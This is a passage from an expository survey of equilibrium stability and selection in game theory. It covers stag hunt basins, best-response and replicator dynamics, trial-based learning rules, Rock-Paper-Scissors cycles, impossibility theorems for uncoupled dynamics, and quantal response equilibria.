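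Milchtaich (2017), in an earlier paper also called *Static Stability in Games*, calls static stability "arguably the more basic, fundamental concept". The game alone determines whether an equilibrium is statically stable, whereas dynamic stability depends on an extra assumption, and different assumptions can give different answers. Static stability also supports a version of Samuelson's correspondence principle. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) found that when all players start to care more about their total payoff, everyone can end up worse off, even if the equilibria are stable under the replicator dynamic, but not if they are statically stable.

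The argument is weaker when the aim is to predict where play will go. In two of Milchtaich's examples, player 1 earns 3x₁x₂ − x₁², so player 1's best reply is 1.5 times player 2's action. Player 2's best reply is −x₁ in game A and 0 in game B. Both games have a single equilibrium at (0, 0).

| Test | Game A | Game B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static | Stable | Unstable |
| Gradual adjustment | Stable | Stable |
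| Taking turns to play best replies | Diverges | Reaches equilibrium |

In game B, player 2 earns −x₂²/2. In a move from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the players lose 8.5 in total if player 1 moves first. If player 2 moves first, player 2 loses 4.5 and player 1 then gains 14, for a total gain of 9.5. The average over the two orders is a gain of 0.5, so the equilibrium fails the static test, even though player 2 has no reason to make a move that lowers its own payoff.

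The result also depends on comparing one player's payoffs with another's. Halving player 1's payoffs in game B doesn't change anyone's best replies, but it makes the equilibrium statically stable. Milchtaich acknowledges that the test needs a common scale for payoffs and suggests that money could provide one. Play in game B returns to the equilibrium whether the players adjust gradually, take turns or jump at the same time, so the equilibrium's static instability is a poor guide to what they would do.

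## Do different adjustment rules favour the same equilibrium?

Milchtaich objected to dynamic stability because an equilibrium can be stable under one law of motion and unstable under another. How often this happens depends on the kind of equilibrium and the number of actions. The two most common laws, the best-response dynamic and the replicator dynamic, give the same result for strict equilibria.

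### Why strict equilibria are stable

At a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium action earns more than any other. Average payoffs change gradually as the mix of actions changes, so the same action still earns the most in every state close enough to the equilibrium. With finitely many actions there is a smallest payoff gap, so the equilibrium action earns more than every alternative throughout a single neighbourhood.

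Inside that neighbourhood, everyone who revises under the best-response dynamic chooses the equilibrium action, so the share playing other actions shrinks towards zero. Under the replicator dynamic, the equilibrium action earns more than average, so its share grows towards one.

In the stag hunt, all-Hare and all-Stag are asymptotically stable under both the replicator dynamic and the best-response dynamic, so we can't use local stability to choose between them. The two dynamics differ only in speed. The replicator dynamic is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), where x is the share of stag hunters. A few stag hunters in an all-Hare population die out at a rate of about 3, because each earns about 3 less than the others, while a few hare hunters in an all-Stag population die out at a rate of about 1. Under the best-response dynamic, both rates are 1.

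The agreement extends well beyond these two rules. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) proved that every regular ESS is asymptotically stable under the best-response dynamic and two broad families of other rules. Earlier work had shown the same for imitation. For strict equilibria to be stable, *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2012) requires only that the correlation between growth rates and payoffs across actions stay above some fixed positive number near the equilibrium.

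This condition allows the equilibrium action's share of the population to fall for a while. Suppose that at equilibrium, action 1 earns 10, action 2 would earn 9 and action 3 would earn 0, and that 5% of the population has switched to action 3. If those people move to action 2 and another 1% of the population joins them from action 1, action 1's share falls from 95% to 94%. But the average loss from not playing action 1, valued at the equilibrium payoffs, falls from 0.5 to 0.06. Sandholm's proof shows that this loss keeps falling as long as play is changing, so a population that starts near the equilibrium stays near it. If there is no other resting point nearby, play returns to the equilibrium.

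### Ranking equilibria by their basins

A natural next step is to prefer the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction. In the stag hunt, that is all-Hare, whose basin covers three quarters of the line. The ranking is the same under both rules. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, point out that in any symmetric two-action game with a single population, both rules move play in the same direction from every state, because there are only two directions and the action with the higher payoff gains under either rule.

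In these games the ranking also coincides with risk dominance, because the larger basin contains the even split and the risk-dominant action is the best reply to it.

Basin size gives the probability of reaching an equilibrium only if every starting share is equally likely. If a village has a tradition of hunting stag and 90% of hunters start with Stag, they will end at all-Stag, and the size of the other basin is irrelevant.

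### A third action can reverse the outcome

With three actions the two rules can disagree, because the second-best action can grow under the replicator dynamic but not under the best-response dynamic. Often this matters little. In a three-action game that Haruvy and Stahl had used in experiments, Golman and Page found that the two sets of basins differ only by a sliver. They then constructed games in which the basins barely overlap. Here is one of them:

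| Own action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −123 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All-1 and all-2 are strict equilibria. All-3 is not an equilibrium, because action 2 does better there. If a third of the population starts with each action, action 1 initially earns −1.4, action 2 earns −39.7 and action 3 earns 0.

Under the best-response dynamic, everyone who revises switches to action 3, and the shares of actions 1 and 2 shrink at the same proportional rate. Action 2 did badly at first only because of its large loss against action 1. Once action 1 falls below 1.6% of the population, action 2 becomes the best reply, and the population moves towards everyone playing action 2.

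Under the replicator dynamic, an action's share grows when its payoff exceeds the average, which is initially −13.7. Action 1 earns well above that, so its share grows from the start. Action 2 earns far less, and its share collapses before action 1 becomes rare enough for action 2 to recover. Play converges to all-1.

Golman and Page replace the 5 with a number N, so that the entries −5, −0.2 and −123 become −N, −1/N and 2 − N³. For N above 2, the rules lead to different equilibria whenever actions 1 and 2 both start with shares above 1/N. These starting points make up (1 − 2/N)² of the total, which is 36% for N = 5 and 96% for N = 100. But near-total disagreement requires extreme payoffs. With N = 100, a player who plays action 2 against action 1 loses almost a million.

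The two rules can also disagree from almost every starting point only if initial incentives are misleading. Suppose an equilibrium action is the best reply over a sizeable region, and also does better than average throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium that doesn't shrink as the payoffs become more extreme. The region and the neighbourhood must then overlap, and both rules lead to the equilibrium from the overlap. In the game above, action 3 is the best reply almost everywhere at first, but nobody plays it in the end.

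Golman and Page concede that these three-action games are unlikely to arise in the real world, but they found the same effect in a stag hunt with predators. With N = 10, the payoffs are

| Own action | Against Hare | Against Stag | Against Predator | Against Prey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Predator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prey | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

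Prey is a botched attempt at cooperation that leaves a player open to exploitation. If only Hare and Stag were available, the population would reach all-Stag from 90% of starting points under either rule. When all four actions start with equal shares, the best-response dynamic leads players to switch quickly to predation, and the other three shares shrink together. By the time prey and stag hunters are each down to 2%, predation earns no more than Hare, but Stag earns only 1.2, so the population settles on Hare. Under the replicator dynamic, the prey die out quickly, stag hunters earn more than average throughout, and the population settles on Stag.

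The replicator dynamic reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium here, whereas the best-response dynamic did in the three-action game, so neither rule is generally better at reaching it.

### Selection probabilities from simulated play

Boucher (2017), in *Selecting Equilibria using Best-Response Dynamics*, uses basins to give each equilibrium a probability instead of selecting one. A computer draws a random action for each player, puts the players in a random order, and has them take turns playing best replies until nobody wants to change. An equilibrium's probability is the share of runs that end there. Boucher restricts the method to games with a generalised ordinal potential, a function that rises whenever a player gains by changing their own action. In these games, a run can't cycle.

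The method is meant for estimating large games from data. If ten people each choose whom to link to, there are more than 10²⁷ possible networks. That is far too many to check one by one for equilibria, but simulating a run is easy.

Two hunters have four starting combinations and two orders of play, which gives eight equally likely cases. If both start with the same action, they keep it. If they start with different actions, the one who moves first copies the other. Each equilibrium therefore gets probability 1/2 for any value of a hare between 0 and 4, so the method doesn't take into account how risky Stag is.

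If twenty hunters each play against all the others, however, the same procedure reaches all-Stag only about 1% of the time, because twenty coin flips rarely put enough hunters on Stag. All-Stag's basin on the line was 25%. All three figures come from best replies and a "uniform" starting point, but drawing each hunter's action uniformly is very different from drawing the population share uniformly.

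Boucher compares the method with risk dominance in a two-player game where joining a project benefits a player only if the other joins too, and the costs of joining are random. When both costs are low enough for joint participation to be an equilibrium, the simulation selects it half the time, while risk dominance selects it exactly when the costs sum to less than the benefit. If the costs are independent and uniformly distributed, the two methods select joint participation with the same overall frequency, although they disagree about individual cases.

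Boucher notes that one could replace the uniform draws with another distribution, including one estimated from data. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) cites work by Hakim and colleagues on a similar calculation for sink equilibria, sets of states that play cannot leave once it enters them.

### Judging actions by a few trials

In both the best-response and replicator dynamics, an action's growth depends on its average payoff in the population. In 1998, Osborne and Rubinstein described a less informed player, someone new to a town who tries each route to work a few times and then sticks with the one that went best. In *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Sethi (2000) turned this idea into a dynamic in which players try each action once. In *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019)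 generalised it to any number of trials.

In the simplest version, a player who revises tries every action k times, each time with a new random partner, and adopts the action with the highest total payoff. The player does not need to know the payoffs, or even that they are playing a game, unlike someone who best-replies to a sample of others' actions.

Take the stag hunt with k = 2. Two trials of Hare always yield 6. Two trials of Stag yield 8 if both partners hunt stag, but at most 4 otherwise. A reviser therefore chooses Stag only after meeting two stag hunters, which has probability x², and

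dx/dt = x² − x

This is negative for every x between 0 and 1. If 99% of the population hunts stag, only 98% of revisers choose Stag, and the share keeps falling until everyone hunts hare. All-Stag is therefore unstable, even though it is a strict equilibrium.

| Trials of each action | Chance that a reviser chooses Stag | All-Stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x | Neutral: every state is at rest |
| 2 | x² | Unstable |
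| 3 | x³ | Unstable |
| 4 | x⁴, plus some ties | Depends on how players break ties |
| 5 | x⁵ + 5x⁴(1 − x) | Stable, if x starts above about 0.87 |

The slope test still works if we replace the best reply with the chance of choosing Stag. With two trials this chance is x², and with three it is x³. Their slopes at x = 1 are 2 and 3, so small displacements grow and the equilibrium is unstable. With five trials, Stag still earns more than Hare after one failed hunt, by 16 to 15. A player chooses Hare only after at least two failures, so the slope at x = 1 is 0 and the equilibrium is stable. But its basin is only about 13% of the line, roughly half its size under the best-response dynamic.

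Sandholm and colleagues call hare hunters "spoilers" in this situation, because meeting one ruins a trial of the equilibrium action. An equilibrium can also fail because a rare action makes an invading action look good. Suppose two players each earn 1, 2 or 3 by matching on action 1, 2 or 3, and nothing if they don't match. In *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022) show that the equilibrium where everyone plays action 1 is unstable when players try each action twice. Two trials of action 1 normally yield a total of 2, but a player who tries action 3 twice and meets one action-3 player earns 3. With four trials, action 1 normally yields 4, so one such meeting is no longer enough and the equilibrium is stable. Having few trials works against a low-paying equilibrium in this game but against the payoff-dominant one in the stag hunt.

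Even an equilibrium in dominant actions can be unstable. In one of Sethi's examples, action 1 always earns 1 more than action 2 and 2 more than action 3, whatever the opponent does:

| Own action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose 99% of the population plays action 1, and players who revise try each action once and adopt the one that yielded the most. Trying action 1 will probably yield 2. A player trying action 2 has a 1% chance of meeting someone who doesn't play action 1, and would then get at least 4. A player trying action 3 has the same chance of getting at least 3. Nearly 2% of revisers therefore adopt a dominated action, nearly twice the share that currently plays one. Sethi found a stable state in which 52% play action 1, 28% play action 2 and 20% play action 3.

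The number of people in each interaction also matters. Suppose each member of a group chooses an effort of 1, 2 or 3 and earns twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. If nearly everyone chooses 3 and a small share ε chooses 1, a single trial of effort 3 in a group of fifteen has a chance of about 14ε of including someone who chooses 1, and then yields −1. A single trial of effort 2 will probably yield 2. Effort 3 therefore does worse than effort 2 in the trials of far more people than the ε who choose 1. Izquierdo and Izquierdo show that, with one trial, the highest-effort equilibrium is unstable in any group of more than two, whereas the lowest-effort equilibrium is stable.

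### What depends on the rule

When a small share ε of people deviate from a strict equilibrium, its stability depends on whether they mislead more or less than a share ε of the people who revise into deviating too. Under rules based on average payoffs, deviators mislead nobody when ε is small, which is why so many of these rules agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume that average payoffs guide behaviour.

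The rules agree again about which equilibria are stable when players try each action more times. Sandholm and colleagues proved that every strict equilibrium is stable once players try each action often enough. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, found that, with two or more trials, each symmetric strict equilibrium is stable if the number of trials reaches a threshold specific to that equilibrium, and unstable otherwise.

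The single-trial case, which most of the earlier literature studied, doesn't fit this pattern. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a cooperator who meets a defector loses 0.4. Universal defection is stable with one trial, unstable with two or three, and stable again with four or more. With two or three trials, the population settles at a cooperation rate between 24% and 33%. Arigapudi and colleagues think two or three trials is realistic for laboratory experiments, because longer testing costs subjects money and takes effort.

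The number of trials needed for an equilibrium to be stable depends on the payoff margin. All-Stag needs five when a hare is worth 3. If a hare were worth 3.9, all-Stag would need 41, because one failed hunt would exactly cancel the benefit of 39 successful ones, leaving a tie after 40 trials. All-Stag would be a strict equilibrium in both cases, but in the second it would be stable only if players were very well informed.

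The case for all-Hare in the ordinary stag hunt is stronger, because all-Hare is stable and has the larger basin under the best-response dynamic, the replicator dynamic and every trial rule with at least two trials. But that game has only two actions. In games with more actions, a claim that one equilibrium has the larger basin must specify the adjustment rule, and the predator example shows that even actions nobody ends up playing can determine the outcome.

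Existing evidence on how people learn doesn't settle which rule to use. Golman and Page report that models based on beliefs and models based on past success both predict behaviour reasonably well in experiments, many of which used two-action games. They suggest testing people on games like theirs, where the two kinds of learning lead to different equilibria.

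## Can a mixed equilibrium be stable, and what happens when no equilibrium is?

Strict equilibria are stable under most adjustment rules, but many games have no strict equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever the two coins show, one player would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed, with each player showing heads half the time. If that equilibrium is unstable, a stability test leaves nothing to select.

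### Why separate players rarely settle on a mixture

A player's average payoff is linear in that player's own mixture. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, heads earns player 1 2(2q − 1) more than tails, whatever player 1's own probability p is. The replicator dynamic is

- dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)
- dq/dt = 2q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

At the equilibrium, heads and tails earn the same, so a small change in p affects the speed at which q changes but not the speed at which p changes. The matrix that governs small displacements therefore has zeros on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of a matrix sum to its trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero. A displacement dies out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when they sum to zero.

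The argument works for any number of players and actions, provided that everyone mixes over all their actions and nobody meets members of their own population. Under these conditions, either every eigenvalue is purely imaginary and the displacement circles, or at least one has a positive real part and the displacement grows. The argument does not apply to the one-population Hawk–Dove equilibrium, because extra Hawks there reduce what Hawks earn.

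| Game | Eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium | Small displacements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching pennies | ±i | Circle for ever |
| Stag hunt between two separate players | ±0.75 | Grow, unless the hunters' displacements exactly offset each other |
| Three players in a ring, each wanting to differ from the next | −0.5 and 0.25 ± 0.43i | Spiral outwards |

In matching pennies, play that starts at (0.6, 0.5) passes through (0.5, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) and returns to where it began. The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays at 0.06, so play neither converges to the equilibrium nor spirals away from it.

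A small change to the dynamic can end the circling. If the players follow the same equations in steps of 0.1 units of time, small circles grow by about 37% per circuit. Under the best-response dynamic, play converges to the equilibrium. The distance |2p − 1| + |2q − 1| shrinks at a proportional rate of 1, so from (0.6, 0.5) it falls from 0.2 to 0.01 in three units of time. As before, gradual adjustment towards the best reply stabilises an equilibrium whose matrix of reply slopes has purely imaginary eigenvalues, however steep the slopes are.

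### Which mixed equilibria can players learn?

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, turn this difference into a general criterion. They assume that each player follows a rule that moves them in a direction that raises their own payoff, though not necessarily the steepest one, and different players may use different rules. A mixed equilibrium is uniformly stable if the eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every combination of such rules.

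Let J be the matrix showing how each player's marginal payoffs respond to everyone's strategies, and let H contain one positive-definite block for each player. Uniform stability requires H⁻¹J to have purely imaginary eigenvalues for every such H. With two players and two actions each, H only changes how fast each player adjusts. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues are imaginary whatever these speeds are. In the stag hunt, one eigenvalue is always positive and the other negative, so the mixed equilibrium is not uniformly stable. The condition is pointwise if it holds at the equilibrium, and local if it holds throughout a region around it.

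So and Ma link this criterion to the players' welfare. An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative makes every player better off. Strategic Pareto optimality applies the same test after subtracting from each player's payoff whatever that player would have earned by keeping to the equilibrium strategy while the others changed theirs. They prove that a locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal, at least compared with nearby alternatives.

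In the stag hunt, the remaining payoff to each hunter is 4(p − 3/4)(q − 3/4). Both gain if p and q rise together, so the equilibrium isn't strategically Pareto optimal. In matching pennies, whatever one player gains the other loses, so no change can benefit both.

In the proof, when some players are slowed almost to a standstill, the eigenvalues for the remaining players must still be purely imaginary. Any nonzero eigenvalues come in pairs such as 2i and −2i, whose product is positive, so the determinant for any group of players can't be negative, though it can be zero. A classical theorem then implies that every nearby alternative leaves at least one player no better off.

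Strategic Pareto optimality is a weaker form of collective rationality than it sounds. Suppose each player in matching pennies also receives 5 whenever the other shows heads. Neither player can affect their own bonus, so incentives and learning are unchanged, and the equilibrium is still strategically Pareto optimal. But each player gets only 2.5 on average in equilibrium, whereas if both showed heads, one would get 6 and the other 4.

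So and Ma also study learning in which players move a fraction λ of the way towards a noisy best reply each round. In matching pennies with a logit reply at noise level η, the matrix of reply slopes has eigenvalues ±i/η. Play converges if λ is below 2η²/(1 + η²), which is about 0.02 when η = 0.1 and 0.0002 when η = 0.01. In the stag hunt with η = 0.1, the noisy equilibrium near 3/4 has eigenvalues of about ±6.8. The positive eigenvalue exceeds 1, so no value of λ makes this equilibrium stable.

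More generally, if a game's only equilibrium is mixed and locally uniformly stable, play converges to the nearby noisy equilibrium for every smoothing rule in the class studied, if the steps are small enough. Less noise brings that equilibrium closer to the true one but requires smaller steps. After T rounds, the remaining error is of order T^(−1/2), so reducing it tenfold takes roughly a hundred times as many rounds. The result applies only to play that starts close to equilibrium, and how close it must start may depend on the noise level.

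Pointwise uniform stability is necessary for this kind of convergence. Without it, some smoothing rules make the noisy equilibrium unstable at low noise, whatever the step size. So and Ma suspect that almost all smoothing rules do this, but they have proved only that some do.

### Rock–Paper–Scissors

A single population's only equilibrium can also be mixed and unstable. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with a payoff of 0 for a tie, the only equilibrium is always for a third of the population to play each action, but whether it is stable depends on the payoffs for winning and losing.

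| Payoff from winning | Payoff from losing | Growth rate of a displacement | Replicator dynamic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1 | −1/6 | Spirals in to the equilibrium |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | Circles |
| 1 | −2 | 1/6 | Spirals out to the edge |

In rock-paper-scissors, an uneven population has more ties than an even one. If a win gains one point more than a loss takes away, ties lower the average payoff. A population split 50%, 30% and 20% then earns 0.31 on average, while someone in it who mixed evenly would earn 0.33. The even mixture is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), and play returns to it after a displacement. If a loss takes away one point more than a win gains, ties raise the average payoff. The same uneven population then earns −0.31, while someone who mixed evenly would earn −0.33, so displacements from the even mixture grow.

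In the game with a loss of 2, the replicator dynamic eventually brings the population close to all-Rock, then all-Paper, then all-Scissors, with each phase lasting about twice as long as the one before. The best-response dynamic leads to a cycle of fixed size. Its corners, written as the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors, are

- (4/7, 1/7, 2/7), where Paper becomes the best reply
- (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), where Scissors becomes the best reply
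- (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), where Rock becomes the best reply

Along each side of this triangle, the share playing the current best reply grows while the other two shares halve. Economists call it the Shapley triangle, after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 found the first example of learning that fails to converge. *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 1995) showed that the running average of play under the replicator dynamic follows the same triangle.

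*Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Viossat, 2012) explains why the best-response dynamic ends up there. As long as everyone who revises switches to the current best reply, that action's payoff moves towards 0, the payoff it earns against itself. The highest available payoff therefore approaches 0 from any starting point except the equilibrium. At the equilibrium it is −1/3, so play that starts nearby moves away.

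With a win of 2 and a loss of 1, the highest payoff also falls towards 0, but it can't go below 1/3, its value at the equilibrium. If everyone starts with Rock, the highest payoff starts at 2, and play reaches the equilibrium after 1.79 units of time. If the stakes differ between the three pairings, the best-response dynamic cycles outwards when the product of the three losses exceeds the product of the three wins, all measured relative to a tie.

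### Predicting the average of a cycle

A cycle may still have a predictable average, but the running average does not always settle. Under fictitious play, players choose the best reply to the average of what others have done so far. In rock-paper-scissors with a win of 1 and a loss of 2, players repeat one strategy along each side of the triangle until the other two strategies' shares of past play have halved. A side that begins after 1,000 rounds therefore takes another 1,000, and the next takes 2,000. The running average keeps moving round the triangle.

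*Learning in games with unstable equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) assumes instead that players give more weight to recent rounds. If beliefs move 1% of the way towards the latest action each round, the believed share of an action that players have stopped choosing halves in 69 rounds, however long the game has lasted. Players choose Rock for 69 rounds, then Paper for 69, then Scissors for 69. Beliefs keep cycling, but the long-run average is a third of each. Benaïm and colleagues call this average the TASP, short for "time average of the Shapley polygon".

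Here the TASP happens to equal the Nash equilibrium. To separate the two, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, used a game with a fourth action, Dumb, in which the payoffs to the row player are

| Own action | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against Dumb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| Paper | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Scissors | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
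| Dumb | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The only equilibrium puts half the weight on Dumb and a sixth on each of the other actions, and all four then earn 45. But a loss pays 90 less than a tie while a win pays only 30 more, so play cycles away from the equilibrium. Once Rock, Paper or Scissors is the best reply, Dumb never becomes the best reply again. Its payoff approaches 90 only as its share approaches zero, and the best of the other three still earns more. The TASP therefore puts a third of the weight on each of Rock, Paper and Scissors, and none on Dumb.

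If a tie pays 60 and a win 150, the Nash equilibrium is the same, but it is now stable and Dumb should be played half the time. Stability therefore gives very different predictions for two games with the same equilibrium, and Cason and colleagues tested those predictions in the laboratory.

A cycle can also draw play away from a stable equilibrium. *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium* (Viossat, 2008) adds a different fourth action to the game with a win of 1 and a loss of 2. The new action earns about −0.13 against each of the original three and 0 against itself, while each of the original three earns −0.2 against it. The game's only equilibrium is for everyone to play the fourth action, and this equilibrium is strict. But on the Shapley triangle the best of the original three earns 0, more than the fourth action does, so nobody switches to the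 fourth action. Under the best-response dynamic, the fourth action dies out from every starting point where it isn't already a best reply.

Viossat's later work goes further with a six-action game made up of two Rock–Paper–Scissors cycles. The only equilibrium mixes the first three actions equally. Play that cycles among these actions eventually reaches a point where action 4 is the best reply, then enters the second cycle and stays there. The best-response dynamic eliminates every equilibrium action from almost all starting points, even after small changes to the payoffs.

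### Could a better adjustment rule always reach equilibrium?

These failures might reflect a poor choice of rule. Two theorems show that no deterministic rule can succeed in every game, given certain requirements.

| Requirement | Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) | Milionis and colleagues (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a player's adjustment may depend on | Everyone's current strategy and the player's own payoffs | Everyone's current strategy and all payoffs |
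| Form of the rule | Smooth and in continuous time | Continuous, in continuous or discrete time |
| Convergence | From every start to the only equilibrium, where every eigenvalue has a negative real part | A single quantity falls along every path outside equilibrium and is constant on each component |
| Where every rule fails | Somewhere among the games close to a particular game, each with one equilibrium | In a particular game with a continuum of equilibria |

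Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* calls a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment doesn't depend on other players' payoffs. The theorem doesn't assume that players try to increase their own payoffs, so it covers far more rules than best reply and imitation.

One proof uses the three-player ring game, which James Jordan introduced in 1993. In equilibrium, each player chooses action 1 with probability 1/2. Suppose we raise player 3's reward from 1 to about 1.04 for choosing action 1 when player 1 chooses action 2. Player 1's equilibrium probability then rises to 0.51, which makes player 3 indifferent between the two actions, and the other players' probabilities stay at 1/2. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest at this new equilibrium.

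But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule, which can't depend on the other players' payoffs, must move player 1 in the same way in both. So player 1 must also be at rest at 0.51 in the original game, and by the same argument at every probability close to 1/2. The same holds for the other players, so the diagonal entries are all zero. The trace is therefore zero, and the eigenvalues can't all have negative real parts.

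The same failure can occur with a strict equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players choose points in a disc, and near the centre each wants to be twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. The centre is the only equilibrium, and it is strict, yet uncoupled rules can't guarantee convergence to it across nearby games.

Uncoupled rules do converge in some families of games, including two-person zero-sum games and potential games. Randomness and memory also help. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, found that if a game has a pure equilibrium (one without mixing), players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can be almost certain to reach one.

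*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) allows the rule to use everyone's payoffs, but requires that play starting at any Nash equilibrium stay there. Its example is a two-player game with three actions per player, in which the equilibria form a closed loop.

The proof uses the hole in the middle of the loop. If a rule converged in their sense, then after enough time it would carry every state into a thin tube around the loop. The space of all strategies has no holes, so we can shrink a copy of the loop to a point without leaving that space. Applying the rule to every stage of the shrinking would move all the stages into the tube while leaving the original loop where it was. The loop would then shrink to a point inside the tube, which is impossible because the tube surrounds the hole.

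Their definition of convergence is stricter than the ordinary one. If a disc is stretched across the loop and play flows across it from the bottom edge to the top, every path ends at an equilibrium, so play converges in the ordinary sense. But each path also begins at an equilibrium, and a quantity that must have the same value at both ends of a path cannot fall along it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, confirm that rules that converge in the ordinary sense exist for this game.

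The example is also degenerate, meaning it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. In any nondegenerate game, a theorist can choose one equilibrium and define a rule that moves play straight towards it, slowing to a halt at any other equilibrium on the way. This rule satisfies the definition but does not explain selection, since the theorist has already chosen the outcome. It also requires finding an equilibrium, which can be very hard in large games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule for nondegenerate games faces a similar computational obstacle. They found such obstacles for three families of rules, but the general question is open.

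*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) also extends the theorem to approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the paper's calculations allow gains of up to about 0.09. This version also covers nondegenerate games, but it requires the rule to stay at rest at every approximate equilibrium, even though players there could still improve their payoffs. Neither version covers random rules. For example, jumping to random states until one is approximately an equilibrium would eventually work, though it could take extremely long.

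### Predicting a set of states

The theorems mean that we can't rely on a stability test to pick an equilibrium in every game, and in Rock–Paper–Scissors with heavy losses it picks none. They don't rule out using stability to choose between equilibria in a particular game. The stag hunt, for example, still has two stable equilibria.

Some authors conclude that we should predict whatever set of states attracts play, even if it contains no equilibrium. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes a general version based on Charles Conley's work on dynamical systems. A state is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return with the help of occasional jumps, however small we require the jumps to be. Equilibria and repeating cycles both qualify. Conley proved that every path of a deterministic system approaches the chain recurrent set, so this prediction always exists.

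However, the chain recurrent set can be a weak prediction. In matching pennies under the replicator dynamic, it includes every state, because play circles from wherever it starts. The set also depends on the adjustment rule. Under the best-response dynamic, play in the same game converges to the equilibrium, so the set contains only that state.

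## Which equilibrium survives when the reply rule itself is slightly noisy?

If a few hunters switch actions, play returns to the equilibrium it started from, whether all-Hare or all-Stag, so this test can't select between them. Small imperfections in how the hunters reply can. Hunters might sometimes pick the worse action, judge the population from a handful of observations, or be slightly unsure what a hare is worth. Each imperfection favours all-Hare in the stag hunt, but in larger games they can favour different equilibria.

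### The logit reply

Under the logit reply, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η is the noise level, measured in the same units as payoffs. The formula describes players who see each payoff with a private random error, drawn from a particular distribution, and pick whichever action looks best. When η is very large, they choose all actions with nearly equal probability, and as η approaches zero, the logit reply approaches the best reply.

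In the stag hunt, Stag earns 4x and Hare earns 3, so the share who choose Stag in reply to x is

F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(4x − 3)/η))

A fixed point of a noisy map like this is a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced. Players in such an equilibrium make mistakes, but they reply to what the others actually do, mistakes included. The slope of F at a fixed point is 4x(1 − x)/η, so the slope test works as before. At η = 0.25 the results are

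| Share hunting stag | Slope of F | Stable under gradual adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000006 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 0.867 | 1.84 | No |
| 0.972 | 0.43 | Yes |

The noise disrupts all-Stag much more than all-Hare. At all-Hare, a hunter who picks the wrong action loses 3, twelve times the noise level, and makes this mistake about once in 160,000 choices. At all-Stag, a hunter who picks the wrong action loses only 1 and does so about once in 56 choices. These mistakes make Stag less attractive to everyone else, so the share hunting hare rises further, to 2.8%.

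As η increases, the upper two fixed points move toward each other. They meet at x = 0.925 when η is about 0.279, and above that noise level neither exists. If noise rises past 0.279, a stag-hunting population therefore collapses to almost all Hare, and lowering the noise afterward won't restore stag hunting.

Harris, McCallum and Harré, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, prove that only two kinds of sudden change are possible in two-player games with two actions. The change described here is a fold, in which two equilibria meet and vanish. The other kind is a cusp, in which three merge into one. The earlier social-interactions map, tanh(Jm), is a logit reply in different units and has a cusp at J = 1.

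### Following the branch as noise falls

As η approaches zero, the three fixed points approach 0, 3/4 and 1, so requiring a nearby noisy equilibrium rules out none of the original equilibria. Yi (1999) points out in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* that in finite games every strict equilibrium is the limit of some sequence of logit equilibria.

McKelvey and Palfrey's way of choosing one is to start with infinite noise, where there is a single fixed point, and follow it as the noise falls. In the stag hunt this gives

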